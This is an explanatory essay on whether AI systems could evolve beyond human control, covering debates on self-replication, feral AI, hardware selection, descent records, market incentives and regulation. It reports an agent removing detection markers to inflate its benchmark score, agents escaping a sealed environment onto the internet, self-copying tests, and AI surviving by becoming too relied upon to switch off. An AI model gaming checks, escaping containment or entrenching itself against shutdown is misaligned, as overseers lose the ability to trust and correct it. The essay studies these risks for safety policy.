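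In July 2026 Boudry published a shorter version of his case as a letter in *PNAS*, where *Evolvable AI* had appeared. He called the paper's account of how close the danger is "overstated". Müller and colleagues replied that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million tasks, 100,000 tests have a 90% chance of missing the failure, yet the model would fail about a thousand times in a billion tasks.

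Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that until recently, breeders always judged animals by appearance and behaviour. However, a flaw in a model is present in every copy, whereas a dangerous dog is a single animal.

The reply also argues that deception could give AI power over people, which could let it start reproducing freely. Boudry thinks current systems only appear to deceive. They learned from text by people who lie, so they sometimes produce lies, but they gain nothing from doing so. A butterfly's false eyespots, by contrast, help it survive and pass on its genes. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution has made AI deceptive, but it matters less for safety, since an agent can defeat a test without benefiting from it. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that removed its detection markers did this, and its high score would have helped it reproduce if the researchers had trusted that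 score.

An AI that lacked only a few of the abilities it needed to reproduce by itself might not have to evolve them. It could instead borrow ready-made code through the kind of horizontal transfer that Stuff describes. The final step from a breeder scenario to an ecosystem scenario could therefore be sudden, and slow progress in evolution experiments would not give much warning.

Müller and colleagues cite recent tests in which AI systems copied themselves, and say models' abilities are improving "at an alarming rate". The tests provide some warning, but the systems copied themselves in a prepared setting. To survive outside it, the copies would also have to keep obtaining computing power and avoid removal.

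Müller and colleagues argue that people should act before that happens. They appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he takes seriously a special rule for irreversible catastrophes, so the two sides are closer on this than their letters suggest.

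### How bad would an escape be?

Both sides think that self-copying AI would be hard to eliminate once it had spread. Müller and colleagues point out that an imperfect attempt to remove it would favour the copies best at avoiding removal. Suppose defenders delete 99.9% of a million copies. If the remaining thousand survived because of an inherited ability to hide, and they doubled every day, there would be a million copies again in ten days, all with that ability.

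Antibiotics cause the same problem in bacteria. On Baym and colleagues' antibiotic plate, bacteria reached the highest dose only when they could first adapt to a moderate one. If AI behaved similarly, gradually tightening weak controls might be worse than starting with strong ones.

Boudry thinks AI will plausibly go feral at some point, through an accident or a malicious release, but he doesn't expect this to end the world. He expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, with domesticated AI helping to hunt down the feral kind. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and predators rarely kill all their prey. He notes that our ancestors were an exception, because they drove several large animal species to extinction. But those animals had no comparable intelligence on their side, whereas people would have the help of domesticated AI.

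People can also lose control over the breeding of animals and plants. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of species that have gone feral, notes that domestication is not always one-way, although it can leave a species less able to thrive in nature. AI selected to serve people might have similar weaknesses if it escaped. It would still need electricity, working computers and replacement parts, which people mostly supply.

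Boudry sees a threat to human survival only if a rogue AI improves so rapidly that defenders never have time to respond. The attacker's speed then matters relative to the defenders' speed, not relative to that of organisms. Rogue software could evolve a million times faster than bacteria and still not win if defensive software improved just as fast. But defenders also need time to notice an attack, agree on a response and install the fix on millions of computers, and people do much of that work.

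In a statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which employs him, Szathmáry warned that a new major transition could lead AI to "replace or at least dominate humans". Only seven or eight such transitions have occurred in nearly four billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026). AI may qualify as a new way of storing and passing on information, since computers can copy learned weights exactly. But that wouldn't mean AI had to replace people. Bacteria still thrive long after the first animals appeared, and language did not replace genes.

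Both sides consider uncontrolled evolution dangerous, accept that nearly all AI evolution so far has taken place under human control, and agree that nobody should release self-replicating agents. They disagree mainly about how soon people could lose control and whether defenders could then contain the damage.

### Selection on hardware

Remmelt Ellen, who writes about AI safety, is more pessimistic. He argues that selection acts on hardware as well as software, and that people could never control the process. If machines eventually made and repaired all their own parts, the designs that lasted would be the ones that made their surroundings better for machines, and such surroundings might not support human life.

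Hardware evolves in the loose sense. Manufacturers make more of the chips that sell well and base new designs on them, now with help from AI. But people still run the mines, factories and power stations. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate themselves completely without human help. This is a strong objection to fears of hardware evolving by itself today, but a weaker reason to dismiss other threats, because harmful software can copy itself onto computers that people have already built.

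Hardware also changes slowly, so Ellen's process would take much longer than changing prompts or code. But *Robot Evolution* suggests that physically evolving robots could do serious harm with only the intelligence of an animal, because of their bodies, numbers and ability to cooperate. They would still need a factory that kept making them.

Ellen's claim that control is impossible is harder to accept. People can control a machine without predicting its every effect, just as a dog breeder can work without understanding every gene. They can limit what it makes, replace its parts or close its factory. If machines ran the whole supply chain, those options might disappear, and Ellen's argument would be much stronger. The argument is therefore a good reason not to build a machine economy that can run without people, but it doesn't show that control is already impossible.

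### Humans and AI as one organism

People and AI might also merge instead of competing. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a proposal by Paul Rainey and his colleague Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual". There is a precedent, since two ancient microbes merged to produce complex cells. The institute calls the idea speculative.

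Working closely together would not be enough. The descendants of one of those microbes are now mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy and pass to the daughter cells when a cell divides. Neither the cell nor its mitochondria can reproduce alone. But children don't inherit a particular AI from their parents. A person can switch models in an afternoon, and one model may serve millions of people.

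Selection could act on a person and an AI as a unit only if the two passed on together the traits that distinguish them from other pairs. If the human partner still reproduced in the usual way, these pairs would adapt slowly. Even a variant with a 10% advantage would take about 6,900 years to spread through a million people, according to the formula for a beneficial mutation. The merger Rainey imagines therefore does little to support the claim that AI will soon evolve too fast for people to control.

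Dependence is a more immediate concern. Hendrycks suggests that an AI could survive by becoming so important to power grids, financial systems or people's personal lives that nobody was willing to switch it off. That could happen without people and AI becoming one organism. A company might find its dependence hard to reverse if it had no staff left who could do the AI's work.

### Limits on copying and records of descent

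Müller and colleagues want AI reproduction to remain under central human control. The HUN-REN statement says this control must be "absolute and complete", but that is no longer possible for models whose weights people have already downloaded. Boudry supports a narrower ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which is more realistic. Such a ban would deter careful developers, but it wouldn't prevent accidents or stop criminals.

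Limits on copying may also fail to prevent some kinds of evolution in AI agents. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to show that selection can act on things that persist without reproducing. A few long-lived agents could change their notes and tools, and those whose changes helped them avoid shutdown would last longest. Regulators would therefore have to consider how long an agent can run and what it can remember, as well as whether it can copy itself.

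Rana and Singh propose that developers of powerful agents keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools, merged models and small sets of added weights. If one model turned out to be dangerous, the developer could find its descendants, much as a food company traces a contaminated batch. Records would be especially useful against subliminal learning. They wouldn't help with open models that people alter in private.

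### Better incentives

Customers and developers can also change what they select for. For example, a market could charge agents for tokens and also fine them for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test this combination, but the averages from their experiment allow a rough estimate. With the original charges and fines, a careful agent that used 443 tokens and got 94% right would lose 373 units per round, while a silent one that used 160 tokens and got 10% right would lose 510. The careful agent would have the advantage, but the market would have to pay more per answer for either to survive.

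This works only if customers check enough of the answers. If they checked half and fined agents for each mistake they found, the careful agent would lose 358 units and the silent one only 285. The two would do equally well if customers checked about two-thirds of the answers. With a larger fine, customers could check fewer.

A market with a faulty check could make matters worse, because faster search brings a system to the wrong target sooner. Hendrycks recommends combining outside institutions, better training goals, and checks on a model's internal workings, so that one safeguard may catch what another misses. He acknowledges that each has weaknesses.

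### When should a system count as evolvable?

Rana and Singh want regulators to ask whether a system can become a lineage. They list five properties to look for, and the table shows how these apply to two systems described earlier.

| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents in the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Starts new copies by itself | Yes, within a run that people set up | No, OpenAI started every agent |
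| Passes on changes | Code and prompts | Messages, notes and tools |
| Produces variation | Agents rewrite their own code | Agents invented new tools and methods |
| Faces selection | Benchmark scores | Some methods spread widely, but success brought no extra copies |
| Can act on the outside world | Little, as it worked on test problems | Yes, after getting onto the internet |

Neither system has all five properties in full, and they lack different ones. A system that combined the first column's copying with the second column's access to the internet would be much more worrying than either. The list is therefore useful, but it doesn't include a threshold for how much of each property is too much. Many ordinary agents already have a memory and a web browser, and the companies that run them constantly compare their performance.

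Rana and Singh suggest more definite release rules. An agent would not be allowed to obtain cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Each version would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and the system would run in a sealed-off environment, with independent records of its riskier actions. Developers would also have to show that they could still shut the system down in unfamiliar conditions. Inspectors could check compliance with most of these rules, but the Hugging Face incident shows that a sealed-off environment may be less isolated than its owner believes.

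### Evaluation and existing rules

Independent evaluators need to work at the same pace as developers. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, while the company was finishing a new model about every six weeks, so much of a thorough assessment may describe systems that are no longer the newest. Testing before release is not enough for agents whose notes and tools change every day. Evaluators would also need continuing access to records of what the agents do.

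Only parts of these proposals are in place.

| Measure | Already in law or practice | Still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on replication | Laws against breaking into computers | A ban on releasing self-replicating agents |
| Tracking of variants | Ordinary records of software versions | Full records of prompts, memories, merges and added weights |
| Changed selection pressures | Companies retrain models that behave badly | Markets and tests designed to avoid selecting for harmful traits |
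| Risk thresholds | Anthropic's own threshold for the speed of AI progress | Thresholds for the ability to evolve |
| Independent evaluation | METR's reviews, with the cooperation of Anthropic and OpenAI | Continuous outside checks that keep pace with new versions |

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Rana and Singh say that current frameworks like these deal mainly with a system's intended use, abilities, transparency, security and human oversight. These frameworks can help address some of the same dangers, but they don't by themselves identify when a product has become a population of agents that persist, change and compete.
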